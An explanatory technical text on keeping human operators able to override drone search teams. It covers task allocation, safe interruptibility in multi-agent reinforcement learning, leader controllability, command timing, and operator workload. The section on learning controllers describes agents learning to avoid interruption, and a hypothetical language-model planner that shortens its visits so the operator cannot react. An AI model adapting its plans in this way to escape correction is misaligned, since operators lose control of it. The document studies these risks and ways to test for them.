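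Vierhauser and colleagues compared the catalogue with recent drone incidents reported by the media and regulators, and asked six experts to use the trees to identify hazards in various scenarios. They concluded that the trees covered a wide variety of uses and helped people think about safety. However, six experts is a small group, and a good match with past incidents does not show that the trees would cover failures that have not happened yet.

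The interaction points should help an analyst find lost commands. At each one, the analyst can ask whether the operator has a command, when it is available, what could refuse or replace it, and how the operator would know it had worked. These questions could also reveal commands missing from an STPA diagram.

Three members of that team, Vierhauser, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, later worked on HIFuzz, which tests running software for hazards. The HIFuzz team reviewed 272 issues that developers had recorded for their system between July 2021 and August 2023 and chose two incidents as starting points: the flight across the geofence, and a hard landing after a pilot took over with the throttle down. Varying the flight modes, throttle positions, wind and geofence settings gave about 160,000 possible tests. The researchers ran 700 of these with software in place of the human, then had a person carry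 out 29 of them in simulation using a real handheld controller.

Four reviewers judged 19 of the 29 outcomes problematic. The researchers had picked the 29 for being abnormal or close to the boundary between types of outcome, so the result doesn't mean that two in three interventions fail. The reviewers disagreed at first about 12 of the 29. For example, it is debatable whether an intervention has failed if the pilot orders the motors to stop and the drone flies home safely.

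The team sorted the problems into eight types. The developers had not known about the tug-of-war or the switch that cut off the handheld controller. Several of the other types concern what happens when a pilot takes over or does not know which mode the drone is in.

One problem was the position of the throttle stick. The PX4 autopilot required the stick to be fully down before take-off, but in the middle if a human took over in flight. Otherwise, the drone could drop to the ground. Pilots therefore had to move the stick while several drones were taking off, and they often left it slightly out of position. The developers rewrote the take-off routine so that the stick could start in the middle, rather than add a reminder that would have increased the pilots' workload.

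Simulated tests can miss faults. For several months, a random take-off bug appeared in about one in seven of this system's real take-offs but never in the simulator. A fault that loses commands could also go unseen in simulation, particularly if it depends on the exact order in which messages arrive over a weak radio link.

### When drone 8 takes over from drone 7

Suppose the command gets through and drone 7 leaves the cliff. An important sector now has no drone, so the task allocator, the part of the team controller that matches drones to sectors, sends drone 8. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the same reaction was useful earlier, when drone 7 had a low battery and drone 8 took over the rest of its sector.

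The following table uses invented figures for three drones and three sectors. The drone rows give the penalty for sending each drone to each sector, which might combine flight time and battery use. The bottom row gives the penalty for leaving a sector empty, which is highest for the cliff because the hiker is most likely to be there.

| | Cliff | Stream | Meadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 7 | 2 | 9 | 12 |
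| Drone 8 | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| Drone 9 | 11 | 7 | 2 |
| No drone | 60 | 30 | 20 |

Each drone can take at most one sector, and no two drones can share a sector. The allocator chooses the combination with the lowest total cost. Before the operator intervenes, it sends drone 7 to the cliff, drone 8 to the stream and drone 9 to the meadow, for a total cost of 2 + 3 + 2 = 7.

The software could record the operator's command in three ways, which lead to different results:

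| What the software records | Cheapest allocation | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Drone 7 has left the team | Drone 8 to the cliff, drone 9 to the stream, meadow empty | 6 + 7 + 20 = 33 |
| Drone 7 may not search the cliff | Drone 8 to the cliff, drone 7 to the stream, drone 9 to the meadow | 6 + 9 + 2 = 17 |
| No drone may search the cliff | Drone 8 to the stream, drone 9 to the meadow, cliff empty | 3 + 2 + 60 = 65 |

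If the software bars only drone 7 from the cliff, drones 7 and 8 swap places, putting drone 8 at the cliff. If it removes drone 7 from the team, two drones move and the meadow goes unsearched, but there is still a drone above the climbers. The cliff stays clear only if the software bars the whole team from it.

The reason is visible in the quantity that the allocator minimizes:

total cost = Σ cᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ + Σ uⱼ (1 − Σᵢ xᵢⱼ)

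Here xᵢⱼ is 1 if drone *i* searches sector *j* and 0 otherwise, cᵢⱼ is the penalty for sending it there, and uⱼ is the penalty for leaving the sector empty. Removing drone 7 sets all of its x values to zero. The 60-point penalty for an empty cliff remains in the sum, so the allocator can still lower the total by sending any other drone there. The operator's command has to be a constraint on the whole team, which in this example is x₇,cliff + x₈,cliff + x₉,cliff = 0. The allocator then excludes every plan that breaks this constraint, however low its total.

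A designer might prefer to add a penalty for flying at the cliff, since a strict rule can leave the software without any valid plan. With a penalty of 40 points, the original plan totals 7 + 40 = 47, still less than the alternative's 65, so drone 7 stays above the climbers. The penalty works only above 58 points, and this threshold can change during the mission. If a witness reports seeing the hiker near the cliff and the penalty for leaving it empty rises to 90, the penalty for flying there has to exceed 88. A strict rule is safer when people are in danger, if the designers decide in advance what happens when it conflicts with another rule. For example, a drone with a nearly empty battery may have no way home except across the cliff.

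The constraint must also last until the operator releases it. If it belongs only to the current plan, the next replan deletes it, and drone 8 sets off ten seconds later. The constraint has to survive a restart of the team controller and apply to any drone that joins the team. The route planner must apply it too, or a drone could cross the cliff on its way from the stream to the meadow. In a decentralized team, every drone needs a copy, including one that was out of radio range when the operator gave the order.

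However, a permanent ban on the whole area would sometimes be the wrong interpretation. If the operator withdrew drone 7 because its camera was faulty, sending drone 8 would be right. "Take drone 7 out of this area" is ambiguous, so the interface should offer separate commands such as "replace this drone" and "clear this area". It could also show the new allocation before the drones carry it out. An operator who reads "Drone 8 will reach the cliff in 40 seconds" might notice the misunderstanding.

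### Team controllers that learn

In the example above, a designer can find out why drone 8 flew by reading the cost table. This is harder if the drones learned their behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually learns to choose those that bring more reward. If an operator's interruptions reduce the reward, training may favour behaviour that makes interruptions less likely.

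In 2016 Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford defined *safe interruptibility* for a single agent. Roughly, interruptions during training must not change what the agent ends up learning to do when nobody interrupts it. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues extended the idea to several agents in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They point out that although a stop button is easy to install, it is hard to train an agent without it learning to avoid being stopped.

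The paper's example has two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Each car earns reward for speed and loses a little for following too closely. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. But when Bob's car is close behind, Adam does not brake because he is afraid of a collision. Bob's car therefore earns more by staying too close, despite the penalty. If snow later makes braking necessary, Adam's brakes still work, but he is afraid to use them. The interruptions to Adam's car changed the behaviour of Bob's car, even though Bob never interrupted his own. Drones in a team could also learn to follow too closely if their operator never stopped a drone while another was flying close behind it.

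The original definition relies on the agent learning the best possible behaviour. With several agents, what is best for one depends on what the others do, and learning may never settle on a stable answer. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore set conditions for the learning process itself, which together they call dynamic safe interruptibility:

- Interruptions must not prevent exploration. However long training continues, the agents must keep trying every action in every situation, even as the probability that they obey an interruption approaches 1.
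- Interruptions must not affect how the agents update their estimates. Given the current estimates, the situation and the action, the next estimate must have the same probability distribution however often the agents obey interruptions.

Q-learning, a common method, has a suitable update rule for the second condition. Each agent keeps a table of Q-values, which estimate the total future reward for taking an action in a situation. After each step it updates one entry:

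new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (reward + γ × best value in the next situation)

The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves, and γ sets the weight given to later rewards. The formula uses the *best* next action, so the update is the same even if the operator then forces a different one. SARSA, a related method, uses the action the agent actually selects next. The operator may have forced that action, so standard SARSA does not qualify.

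Whether Q-learning satisfies the definition for a whole team depends on what each agent can observe. The paper proves that it does for *joint action learners*, which observe every agent's actions and learn a value for each combination of actions, given a suitable update rule and enough exploration. If drone 8 stops on an operator's order and the search goes badly, drone 7 can attribute the result to the combination that included drone 8 stopping.

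*Independent learners* record only their own actions, and the result fails for them even in a simple game. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both earn a point if their choices match. Interruptions force agent A to choose 0 and agent B to choose 1. Suppose B currently prefers 1, explores at random with probability ε, and obeys an interruption with probability θ. When A chooses 0, it earns a point only if B also chooses 0, which has probability (ε/2) × (1 − θ). With ε at 0.2, this is 10% without interruptions and 1% if B obeys 90% of them. A's estimate of the reward for choosing 0 therefore depends on how often somebody interrupts B.

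The remedy is to signal every agent after each step in which any agent was interrupted, and to leave those steps out of the learning. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that independent learners then satisfy the definition, under the same requirements for updates and exploration. The method relies on the paper's assumption that an interruption comes before the agent acts and does not depend on the outcome. If developers discarded only the steps that ended in one particular place, an agent would learn that it could never get there. Developers would break the assumption in this way if they went through flight logs afterwards and marked every flight that ended near the climbers as "interrupted".

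Exploration is a practical obstacle for larger teams. One schedule that meets the paper's condition divides the exploration rate in each situation by the *m*-th root of the number of visits, where *m* is the number of agents. With twelve drones, halving the rate takes 2¹² = 4,096 visits to the same situation. This schedule is designed for the worst case, in which an operator tries to interrupt every agent at every step. According to the paper, faster schedules should work in practice.

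The theorems also assume a finite number of situations, which every agent can observe fully, and a lookup table for the estimates. Real drones fly in continuous space with incomplete information, and a learned controller for them would probably use neural networks. The 2017 paper leaves neural networks to future work and warns that they may overfit to the situations that interruptions create. The result is therefore useful for seeing what can go wrong, but it cannot certify a drone team. If the developers train the controller in simulation and stop its learning before the flight, it cannot learn from interruptions during the mission, but it keeps any behavior it learned in training.

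A team that met the definition of safe interruptibility could still send drone 8 to the cliff, because safe interruptibility preserves what the agents would have learned without interruptions. In a search team, that includes the value of filling an empty sector. A learned controller therefore also needs the operator's area ban as an input or as a limit on its actions, and its developers need to test that every drone stays out of the banned area.

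A team controller could also use a language model to write its plans. The 2017 theorems do not apply to this planner because it has no table of Q-values. It could adapt to interruptions without further training, because its plans depend on its input text, which may include the operator's earlier corrections. For example, a hypothetical planner that had been ordered to leave the cliff three times might plan visits so short that they end before the operator can react. Designers can test for this problem by giving the planner the same situation with and without the record of corrections. The plans should differ only in ways the operator asked for.

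## When commands arrive but cannot steer the team

Even if a command gets through the interface, the team controller and the radio to the right drone, the team may not move as the operator wants. This happens when the drones also respond to one another. If the operator moves one drone, the effect on the rest depends on which drones follow which and how far they have settled after the previous order.

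*Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) lists four ways to direct a swarm: broadcasting a command to all members, selecting a subgroup, adjusting parameters, and directly controlling designated leaders. The last is attractive because the operator flies one drone and the others follow. *Interacting with networks* (Egerstedt, Martini and colleagues, 2012) connects leader control with the aim of having one operator pilot several unmanned aircraft. Control theory can also determine exactly which movements a leader can produce in a simple model of such a team.

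### Three drones in a line

Suppose drones 7, 8 and 9 are flying along the stream at different heights, so they can pass over one another safely. The operator flies one, the leader, by hand. The other two, the followers, each fly towards the drones they have links to. Each link gives a follower a velocity towards the linked drone, and the speed in metres per second is a tenth of the gap in metres, so a 60-metre gap gives 6 m/s. A follower with two links adds the two velocities and stops only at the midpoint between its two neighbours.

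A helicopter has to descend over the stream, and the operator wants to move the two followers apart to make room for it. Drone 8, in the middle, is the leader, and drones 7 and 9 each have a link only to drone 8. If *x* is a drone's position along the stream, *u* is the leader's position and time is in units of ten seconds, the followers obey these equations:

dx₇/dt = −x₇ + u

dx₉/dt = −x₉ + u

The two equations are identical apart from the drone number. Subtracting one from the other gives

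d(x₇ − x₉)/dt = −(x₇ − x₉)

and *u* has disappeared. Nothing the operator does with drone 8 can affect the gap between the followers. If they start 60 metres apart, the gap shrinks to 22 metres after ten seconds and 3 metres after thirty, wherever the leader flies. The operator can move the pair up or down the stream, but cannot separate them.

Now suppose that drone 7, at one end of the line, is the leader. Drone 8 has links to drones 7 and 9, and drone 9 has a link only to drone 8:

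dx₈/dt = −2x₈ + x₉ + u

dx₉/dt = x₈ − x₉

The leader, drone 7, pulls drone 8 directly and drone 9 only through drone 8. Because drone 9 reacts later, the operator can change the gap between drones 8 and 9, for example by flying drone 7 ahead quickly so that drone 8 moves before drone 9 does. The team has the same three drones and two links as before, and only the leader is different.

### The rank test

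The general test uses the same equations in matrix form, dx/dt = Ax + Bu. The vector *x* contains the followers' positions, *A* describes how they affect one another, and *B* describes how the leader affects them directly. For *n* followers, the test puts these columns side by side:

C = [B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B]

The first column describes the leader's direct push, and the later columns describe how that push spreads through the links. The rank of *C* is the number of linearly independent columns. If the rank equals *n*, the operator can steer the followers from any set of positions to any other. If it is lower, the operator cannot influence some combination of their positions.

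| | Leader in the middle | Leader at one end |
|---|---|---|
| A | [[−1, 0], [0, −1]] | [[−2, 1], [1, −1]] |
| B | [1, 1] | [1, 0] |
| AB | [−1, −1] | [−2, 1] |
| Rank of [B, AB] | 1 | 2 |
| What the operator can steer | The followers' average position | Both followers' positions |

With the leader in the middle, *AB* is *B* multiplied by −1, so it adds no new direction. Moving the leader to one end makes *AB* point in a different direction from *B*, which raises the rank to 2.

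Another command may still bring a team that fails this test to safety, so failing does not necessarily mean a loss of controllability. With drone 8 in the middle, the operator cannot separate the followers but could still lead all three drones away from the helicopter. A team that passes may still be unsafe, because the test sets no limit on how far or how fast the leader may have to fly.

For example, suppose all three drones start at the same point and the operator, leading from the end, wants drone 8 at 40 metres and drone 9 at 60 metres. One ten-second solution has the leader starting 400 metres ahead of that point and finishing 440 metres behind it, which no small drone can do. If the operator allows 100 seconds, a similar solution keeps the leader within about 100 metres of the start. The followers also only pass through their target positions. Drone 9 is already moving back towards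 drone 8 at 2 m/s when it reaches 60 metres, and if the leader stops, both followers eventually reach the leader's position.

Even in the slower case, a person would struggle to find the right movements. The IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) lists a related open question about how to measure the difference between networks that are easy for an algorithm to control and those that are easy for a human operator to control.

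### Symmetry and lost links

The two followers on either side of drone 8 are interchangeable, because swapping them would change neither the pattern of links in the network nor the leader's effect on each of them. In *Controllability of Multi-Agent Systems from a Graph-Theoretic Perspective*, Rahmani, Ji and colleagues (2009) prove that any such symmetry among the followers makes a team with one leader uncontrollable. The leader affects interchangeable followers in the same way, so it cannot control the difference between them.

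When twelve drones are linked in a ring with one leader, symmetry limits what the operator can control. The eleven followers form five mirror-image pairs, plus one drone opposite the leader. Egerstedt and colleagues show that the operator can control at most the average position of each pair and the position of the single drone, which makes six quantities for eleven drones. The two drones in each pair drift towards the same position whatever the leader does.

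Extra links can make the problem worse. If all twelve drones are linked to one another, a single leader controls only the average position of the followers. According to Rahmani and colleagues, full control of such a team would take eleven leaders, leaving one follower. If the drones use every link to decide where to fly, adding radio links to help the team survive a failure may therefore make it harder to steer through a leader.

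This also means that a lost link can increase the operator's control. If the link between the leader and one of its neighbours in the ring fails, the ring becomes a line with the leader at one end, and such a line always passes the rank test. Losing a drone can reduce the operator's control. Suppose drones 7, 8, 9 and 10 fly in a line with drone 8 as the leader. The operator can steer all three followers because one is on one side of the leader and two are on the other. When drone 10 goes home with a low battery, drone 8 is in the middle of a three-drone line, and the operator can no longer separate drones 7 and 9. The radio still works and drone 8 follows every command, so a display of link strength would show nothing wrong.

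Checking for symmetry misses some uncontrollable teams. A line of six drones led by the second one is not symmetric about the leader, which has one follower on one side and four on the other. Yet if the drones are numbered 1 to 6 along the line, the combination x₁ − x₃ − x₄ + x₆ shrinks at a fixed rate that the leader cannot change. This is a counterexample to Rahmani and colleagues' statement that a line with an even number of drones is controllable from every position. *On the reachability and observability of path and cycle graphs* (2011) gives the correct rule, which depends on the prime factors of the number of drones. Software should therefore calculate the rank directly and recalculate it whenever a drone or link drops out.

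Designers could break the symmetry on purpose by making one follower respond faster. If drone 9 reacts twice as strongly to drone 8 as drone 7 does, the rank of the three-drone line with the leader in the middle rises from 1 to 2. However, a small difference in response gives only weak control, and the leader has to make large movements to use it. In *Structural Controllability of Multi-Agent Systems subject to Simultaneous Failure*, Rahimian and Aghdam examine whether a team remains structurally controllable, meaning controllable with suitable link strengths, when links and drones fail at the same time.

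### How far the model fits real aircraft

In the equations, a follower can change speed instantly and fly as fast as the rule requires. A real multirotor has to tilt before it accelerates, has a maximum speed and drifts in the wind, while a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air. Real formations also give each drone a fixed offset from its neighbours so that they don't all converge on one point. The symmetry result still applies to the differences from those offsets, so the leader in the middle could not open a gap for the helicopter.

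Rahmani and colleagues assume that the drones' movements never create or break links, but in a valley, a leader that flies behind a ridge may lose the followers it was supposed to steer. Goodrich, Sujit and colleagues (2011), in *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams*, found evidence that teams whose members follow their nearest neighbours are more likely to stay together than teams whose members follow everyone within a set distance, but are less expressive. An operator may have to choose between a team that stays together and one with a wider range of behaviours.

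A different rule for following can reverse the result. In the linear model, a leader at the end of a line can control any number of followers. Klein, Lalish and Morgansen studied agents that respond to the sine of the difference between them, a rule that suits angles such as position around a circle. They proved that a single leader cannot control a chain of four or more such agents. The rank test is therefore most useful early in a design, for finding teams that one leader could not steer even under ideal conditions. Teams that pass still need simulations and flight tests with the actual aircraft.

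### When a second command comes too soon

A swarm can need time to settle after each command. If a new command arrives before then, the swarm may respond worse than it would a little later, an effect researchers call *neglect benevolence*. Neglect tolerance, by contrast, is how well a robot performs without its operator's attention.

The effect can occur even with a single drone that follows the rule above, flying at a tenth of the remaining distance per second. The operator sends it to a point 150 metres away, then immediately decides on a point 50 metres away on the same line. If the operator sends the correction at once, the drone slows as it approaches and takes about 39 seconds to get within a metre of the new point. If the operator waits four seconds, the drone is already within a metre of it, because it flew faster towards the more distant target. A drone with a fixed cruising speed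 would gain nothing from the wait, so the benefit depends on how the controller works.

In a swarm, an early command can also disrupt an agreement that its members are still reaching. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*. Each of 21 participants directed 40 simulated ground robots in a search for 40 targets in an area of 100 by 100 metres. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at once.

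The participants could stop the robots, give them a heading, or make them keep a suitable distance from one another. Each robot interpreted a new heading with a random error, then repeatedly averaged its heading with those of its neighbours until the headings roughly matched. Every new heading command brought the errors back and restarted the averaging.

Each participant worked under three conditions, in random order: with no delay, with a ten-second delay in each direction, and with the same delay plus a display that predicted where the robots would be.

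| Average result | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.86 | 16.71 | 18.86 |
| Commands issued | 27.81 | 17.76 | 18.86 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

The connectivity measure falls to zero when the swarm splits into separate groups. With the delay, participants waited longer between commands and the swarm stayed better connected, which Walker and colleagues take as evidence of neglect benevolence. They also found that operators who used the spacing command more frequently had better-connected swarms and covered more ground, but had larger heading errors.

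This evidence is indirect because the experiment varied the communication delay, not the waiting time. Participants found fewer targets with the delay, even though the swarm was better connected. The predictive display brought their results close to those without a delay, but not above them. The experiment therefore supports the idea that frequent commands disturb a swarm, but does not show that waiting improves the search overall. The participants also had only ten minutes of training, and the robots moved on the ground at half a metre per second.

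Theoretical support is firmer. Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, define the effect formally, prove that it exists for a class of linear systems, and give an algorithm for calculating the best time for the next command. In a later experiment, reported in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) asked people to redirect a swarm from one shape to another and compared the timing of their commands with the calculated optimum. People learned to come close to the optimum, and displays showing the swarm's progress towards agreement could improve their performance.

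A ground station could give similar help during a mission. The 2018 survey *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* suggests estimating neglect benevolence from the time since the last command, how closely the swarm's heading matches the ordered one, and how well the swarm is holding together. The valley operator's screen could then show that the drones are still turning, so the operator does not mistake a slow response for a lost command and resend it.

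Such an estimate should only advise the operator. If the team controller held commands until the calculated moment, a recall could be delayed just as it was in the queue behind the planner. In an emergency, the operator usually doesn't have time to wait for the swarm to settle, and reaction time has already used up part of the time available. An emergency command should therefore work without agreement among the drones. In the experiment by Walker and colleagues, the stop command was an instruction for each robot to stop its motors, so no averaging was needed. A hold could work the same way for hovering drones.

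### The case for central control

A central team controller can avoid the symmetry problem by sending each drone its own task. Every drone then has a separate input, so the team passes the rank test regardless of which drones are neighbors. The operator can order drone 7 upstream and drone 9 downstream without working out how a leader should fly.

Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich argue more broadly for central control in missions where failure could cost lives. The operator deals mainly with the central node, which can explain its decisions. Engineers can make the node's behaviour reproducible, and responsibility for an order is clear. In a decentralized swarm, the operator would have to understand and influence emergent behaviour as it happens, and changing that behaviour often means changing the rules on every drone. They conclude that real-time supervision is poorly suited to such a swarm and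 that approving individual decisions is virtually impossible, though an operator can still set limits beforehand or review the results afterwards.

The paper rates the three architectures on six criteria:

| Architecture | Rated high | Rated medium | Rated low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized | Human integration, predictability, adaptability, efficiency | Communication robustness and fault tolerance, both with backups in place | None |
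| Decentralized | Communication robustness, fault tolerance | Efficiency | Human integration, predictability, adaptability |
| Hybrid | Communication robustness, fault tolerance, adaptability, efficiency | Predictability | Human integration |

These qualitative ratings summarize trends in earlier comparisons and case analyses, and the paper reports no experiment of its own. According to the abstract, centralized architectures with suitable backups "outperform alternatives across all metrics", but in the table they rank below both alternatives on fault tolerance and communication robustness, even with the backups included. The paper later describes the choice between centralized and hybrid control as a trade-off, which fits the ratings better.

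The low rating for human integration in hybrid systems is also questionable. A hybrid system makes its mission-level decisions centrally, and those are the decisions an operator is most likely to want to change. A centralized swarm with all the backups the paper recommends, including delegated decision-making, would also closely resemble a hybrid one.

The biggest weakness of central control for an override is that every command depends on one place. When the team controller froze in the helicopter example, the operator lost control of all twelve drones at once, although the same design would have earned a "High" for human integration a minute earlier. In a decentralized team, a similar crash on drone 7 would leave the other eleven able to receive orders. A software fault shared by all the drones could still stop the whole team, and a spare central node could fail in the same way as the first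 if both run the same program. Separate routes to the aircraft can reduce the dependence on one place.

A designer also cannot tell from the architecture whether the operator has real control. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a report on human-swarm teams in crisis management, argues that meaningful control depends on what operators can see, how the system presents uncertainty, whether they can contest and override its decisions, and how their organizations judge what they do. An operator of a centralized team who sees only "Hold sent" may have less control than one who can watch a decentralized team respond to a stop signal.

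A fair comparison would give the same operators the same mission under all three architectures and make the central node fail in some trials. The researchers could then measure how often and how quickly a hold order takes effect, separately from how well the team searches. A centralized team might search much better than the others while its node is working, yet respond worst to a hold order when the node fails.

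## The time an operator needs and the time the team allows

Even when every part of the override path works, an intervention takes time, and the slowest part is usually the person. The operator has to detect a problem, understand it, decide what to do and send a command, and then the drone has to execute it. The intervention window opens with the first detectable sign of the problem and closes at the moment by which the command must have taken effect. A human can prevent the harm only if the five steps fit inside it:

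detecting + understanding + deciding + sending + executing < intervention window

Suppose drones 7 and 8 are flying towards each other at the same height. They are 20 metres apart and closing at 4 metres a second, so they will meet in 5 seconds. With invented figures, the intervention might go like this:

1. The operator notices two symbols converging on the map (2 seconds).
2. The operator works out that neither drone is going to turn (4 seconds).
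3. The operator decides to make drone 7 climb (2 seconds).
4. The order travels through the software and the radio (0.5 seconds).
5. Drone 7 climbs out of the way (1 second).

The total is 9.5 seconds. The order arrives after 8.5 seconds, when the drones have already collided. A person could help only if the first sign appeared when the drones were at least 4 × 9.5 = 38 metres apart, and exactly 38 metres would leave no margin. If the map is three seconds behind, the drones are 12 metres closer than they appear on it.

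### Hazards that leave no time for a person

Designers can shorten some of the steps. The table applies a few improvements to the same two drones.

| Design | Time needed | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|
| Original steps | 9.5 s | 38 m |
| A clearer display cuts understanding to 1 second | 6.5 s | 26 m |
| An alarm also cuts detection to 0.5 seconds | 5 s | 20 m |
| The drones detect each other in 0.2 seconds and climb without asking | 1.2 s | 4.8 m |

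Even with both the display and the alarm, drone 7 finishes its climb at the moment the drones would have met, so the drones' onboard systems have to handle this hazard. *GURU* likewise argues that an operator giving one input at a time cannot choose routes, resolve collisions, assign objectives and restore radio links for every aircraft in a team before the situation changes again.

Other hazards leave plenty of time. If a helicopter crew reports that it is three minutes from the valley, the operator has time to clear the landing site, and a person is better placed than the software to judge what the crew needs. A designer can sort hazards by estimating how much time each one leaves the operator and comparing that with how long real operators take to act, preferably the slower ones.

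Keeping the drones farther apart or flying them more slowly also gives the operator more time. Drones that stay 60 metres apart leave 15 seconds at the same closing speed, and halving the speed doubles that time. These changes mean a slower search or fewer drones in the valley. For the fastest hazards, the operator influences the outcome before the flight, by choosing the separation distance and what a drone does when another gets too close.

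### How many drones one person can look after

So far the operator has had only one problem to deal with. *Fan-out* is the number of robots that a person can supervise at a required level of performance. The usual estimate uses two quantities. Neglect time is how long a drone works acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it before moving on:

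fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a drone in the valley can fly for 110 seconds without attention and then needs 10 seconds of it, the estimate is that one operator can look after 110 ÷ 10 + 1 = 12 drones. The operator deals with each drone in turn and gets back to the first after 120 seconds, just as it needs help again. If each interaction takes 20 seconds instead, the result is 6.5, so the operator can look after only six.

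The estimate assumes that the drones need help one after another. Suppose a gust pushes four of them towards the ridge at once, and each will hit it in 25 seconds. The operator finishes with the first drone after 10 seconds and the second after 20. The third would take until 30, so the operator loses two drones, despite a calculated fan-out of twelve. When several drones need help at once, an operator who handles them individually can save roughly the window divided by the interaction time. A single command to the whole group avoids this limit, provided the same manoeuvre is safe for every drone.

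Problems often occur at the same time because drones in a team share the same weather, radio relay and software. An average workload calculated as if problems were independent will be too low for the moments when an override matters most.

Requests from the team controller also take up the operator's time. If a new plan needs approval every minute and each review takes 20 seconds, reviews take up a third of that time. In the example above, that leaves enough for eight drones instead of twelve. Less frequent requests would free some of this time, but the drones would fly an older plan for longer. The best interval depends on how quickly plans go out of date, and designers have to find it by testing with people.

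Researchers have studied these limits since the mid-2000s. *A Cognitive Walkthrough of Multiple Drone Delivery Operations*, by Smith, Sadler and colleagues, cites work from that period, including a 2007 chapter by Cummings and colleagues on predicting operator capacity. It also cites a later study in which pilots controlling two to four vehicles had difficulty processing information from separate sources. The early studies that Johnson and colleagues cite gave a higher figure of about twelve supervised vehicles, but the tasks and the automation differed. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical to define a universal limit because it depends on the task, the interface and how the swarm behaves.

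Smith and colleagues, most of them at NASA, asked ten people with experience of crewed or uncrewed flight to imagine monitoring nine delivery drones over San Diego. In the hardest of four scenarios, one drone had a battery failure while a sudden airspace restriction affected several others. The experts' estimates of how many drones one person could manage ranged from 5 to 20 and averaged 13. However, they had viewed the scenarios as slides, at a leisurely pace, while the researchers showed them what the operator would do. The researchers acknowledge that the experts never experienced the time pressure, so 13 is an informed guess rather than a measured capacity.

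### One commander and about a hundred robots

Field evidence is scarce. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous systems, which found that most of the studies took place in laboratories. The major exception for large teams is OFFSET, a DARPA programme for small infantry units working with swarms in cities. It started in 2017 and held six field experiments of increasing difficulty, according to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight*.

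Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, with a plain yes. They studied one team's commanders at the last experiment, held in November 2021 at a mock town on a US Army base. A commander wearing a virtual-reality headset, out of sight of the vehicles, directed drones and ground robots together. On the main days there were 81 to 93 real vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones.

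The commander's orders were mostly "tactics", such as surveying a building, which a central dispatcher translated into instructions for suitable vehicles. The vehicles planned their own routes without the commander steering them, and drones with low batteries could swap places with fresh ones automatically. In the Oregon State University interview *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams attributes the result to this kind of autonomy, with vehicles that recover from problems themselves and need a person less than once every ten minutes. In the fan-out formula, a neglect time of ten minutes and an interaction time of six seconds would give 101 vehicles.

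To measure workload, the researchers recorded heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise. Every five seconds, an algorithm turned these into a score from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counted as overload. Over twelve shifts, about 3% of usable scores (377 of 12,181) reached that level.

Workload was higher than this average in busy periods. On a day with official visitors, the commander tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible, and vehicles blocked one another near the launch area. During the first 35 minutes, 16% of the scores showed overload. The longest continuous overload that day came a little later and lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds, while the commander was trying to work out which vehicles were still active, which the exercise had put out of action and how many drones needed new batteries. This is the understanding step, and with a large team it can take far longer than 4 seconds.

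A commander could be overloaded on this scale and still respond. Adams says both commanders told her they never felt unable to continue. The workload scores also don't measure how long it took from the first sign of a problem until a vehicle stopped, which is the figure needed to compare with an intervention window.

The measurements have other weaknesses. An eye tracker would not fit with the headset, so Adams and colleagues used a model's average instead of measuring visual workload, which is probably a large part of the job in virtual reality. The noise meter repeatedly failed. Stress apparently raised the estimates of physical workload, so some of the overload may have been nervousness in front of visitors. There were only two commanders. Both had helped develop the system and had been on the project since 2017, so a newly trained operator might do much worse.

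"One person" also describes only the command role. Other team members watched for safety in the field, changed batteries and ran the dispatcher. Another OFFSET team, in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), divided the human work into five roles. Its commander followed the situation without directly commanding the swarm, an operator turned the plan into tactics, and a "swarm health engineer" monitored the network and could command individual vehicles. This might be better for overrides, since the person looking at a faulty drone is not also planning the next phase of the mission. But it adds a handover, and briefing a colleague uses some of the time available for the override.

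The day after the visitors came, gusts reached 28 miles an hour, the strongest the team had tried to fly in. Early in the shift, network trouble kept the team from deploying vehicles, and each network restart also required restarting every vehicle and the dispatcher. When the commander prepared an order for a two-drone test flight, the software behind the interface crashed, and the order went out about a minute later. The delay was harmless because the drones had not taken off. If they had been in the air and needed to stop, the same delay would have been about six times the 9.5 seconds in the example above.

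### Acting early is not always better

On the visitors' day, the commander intervened in the traffic jam earlier than usual, which added to the workload. Commanders normally gave blocked vehicles time to clear the jam on their own. Waiting may save the operator effort, but it also risks missing the last chance to help.

Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, studied this choice with 27 people and one simulated ground robot exploring tunnels. Each participant watched four recorded missions in which the robot got stuck or took a poor route, and could intervene once in each by giving the robot a new destination. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to see how much of the tunnel the robot would have explored.

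Novices stepped in earliest, usually at the first obvious sign of trouble. More experienced participants waited until closer to when the robot failed, and the robot covered more ground after their interventions. The robot did not do significantly better with novices' help than on its own. In one of the four missions, it did better alone than with human help, because its mistake came late and few participants recognized it. Novices were about as confident as experts, at 7.0 and 6.8 out of 10, although only 19 participants gave complete answers.

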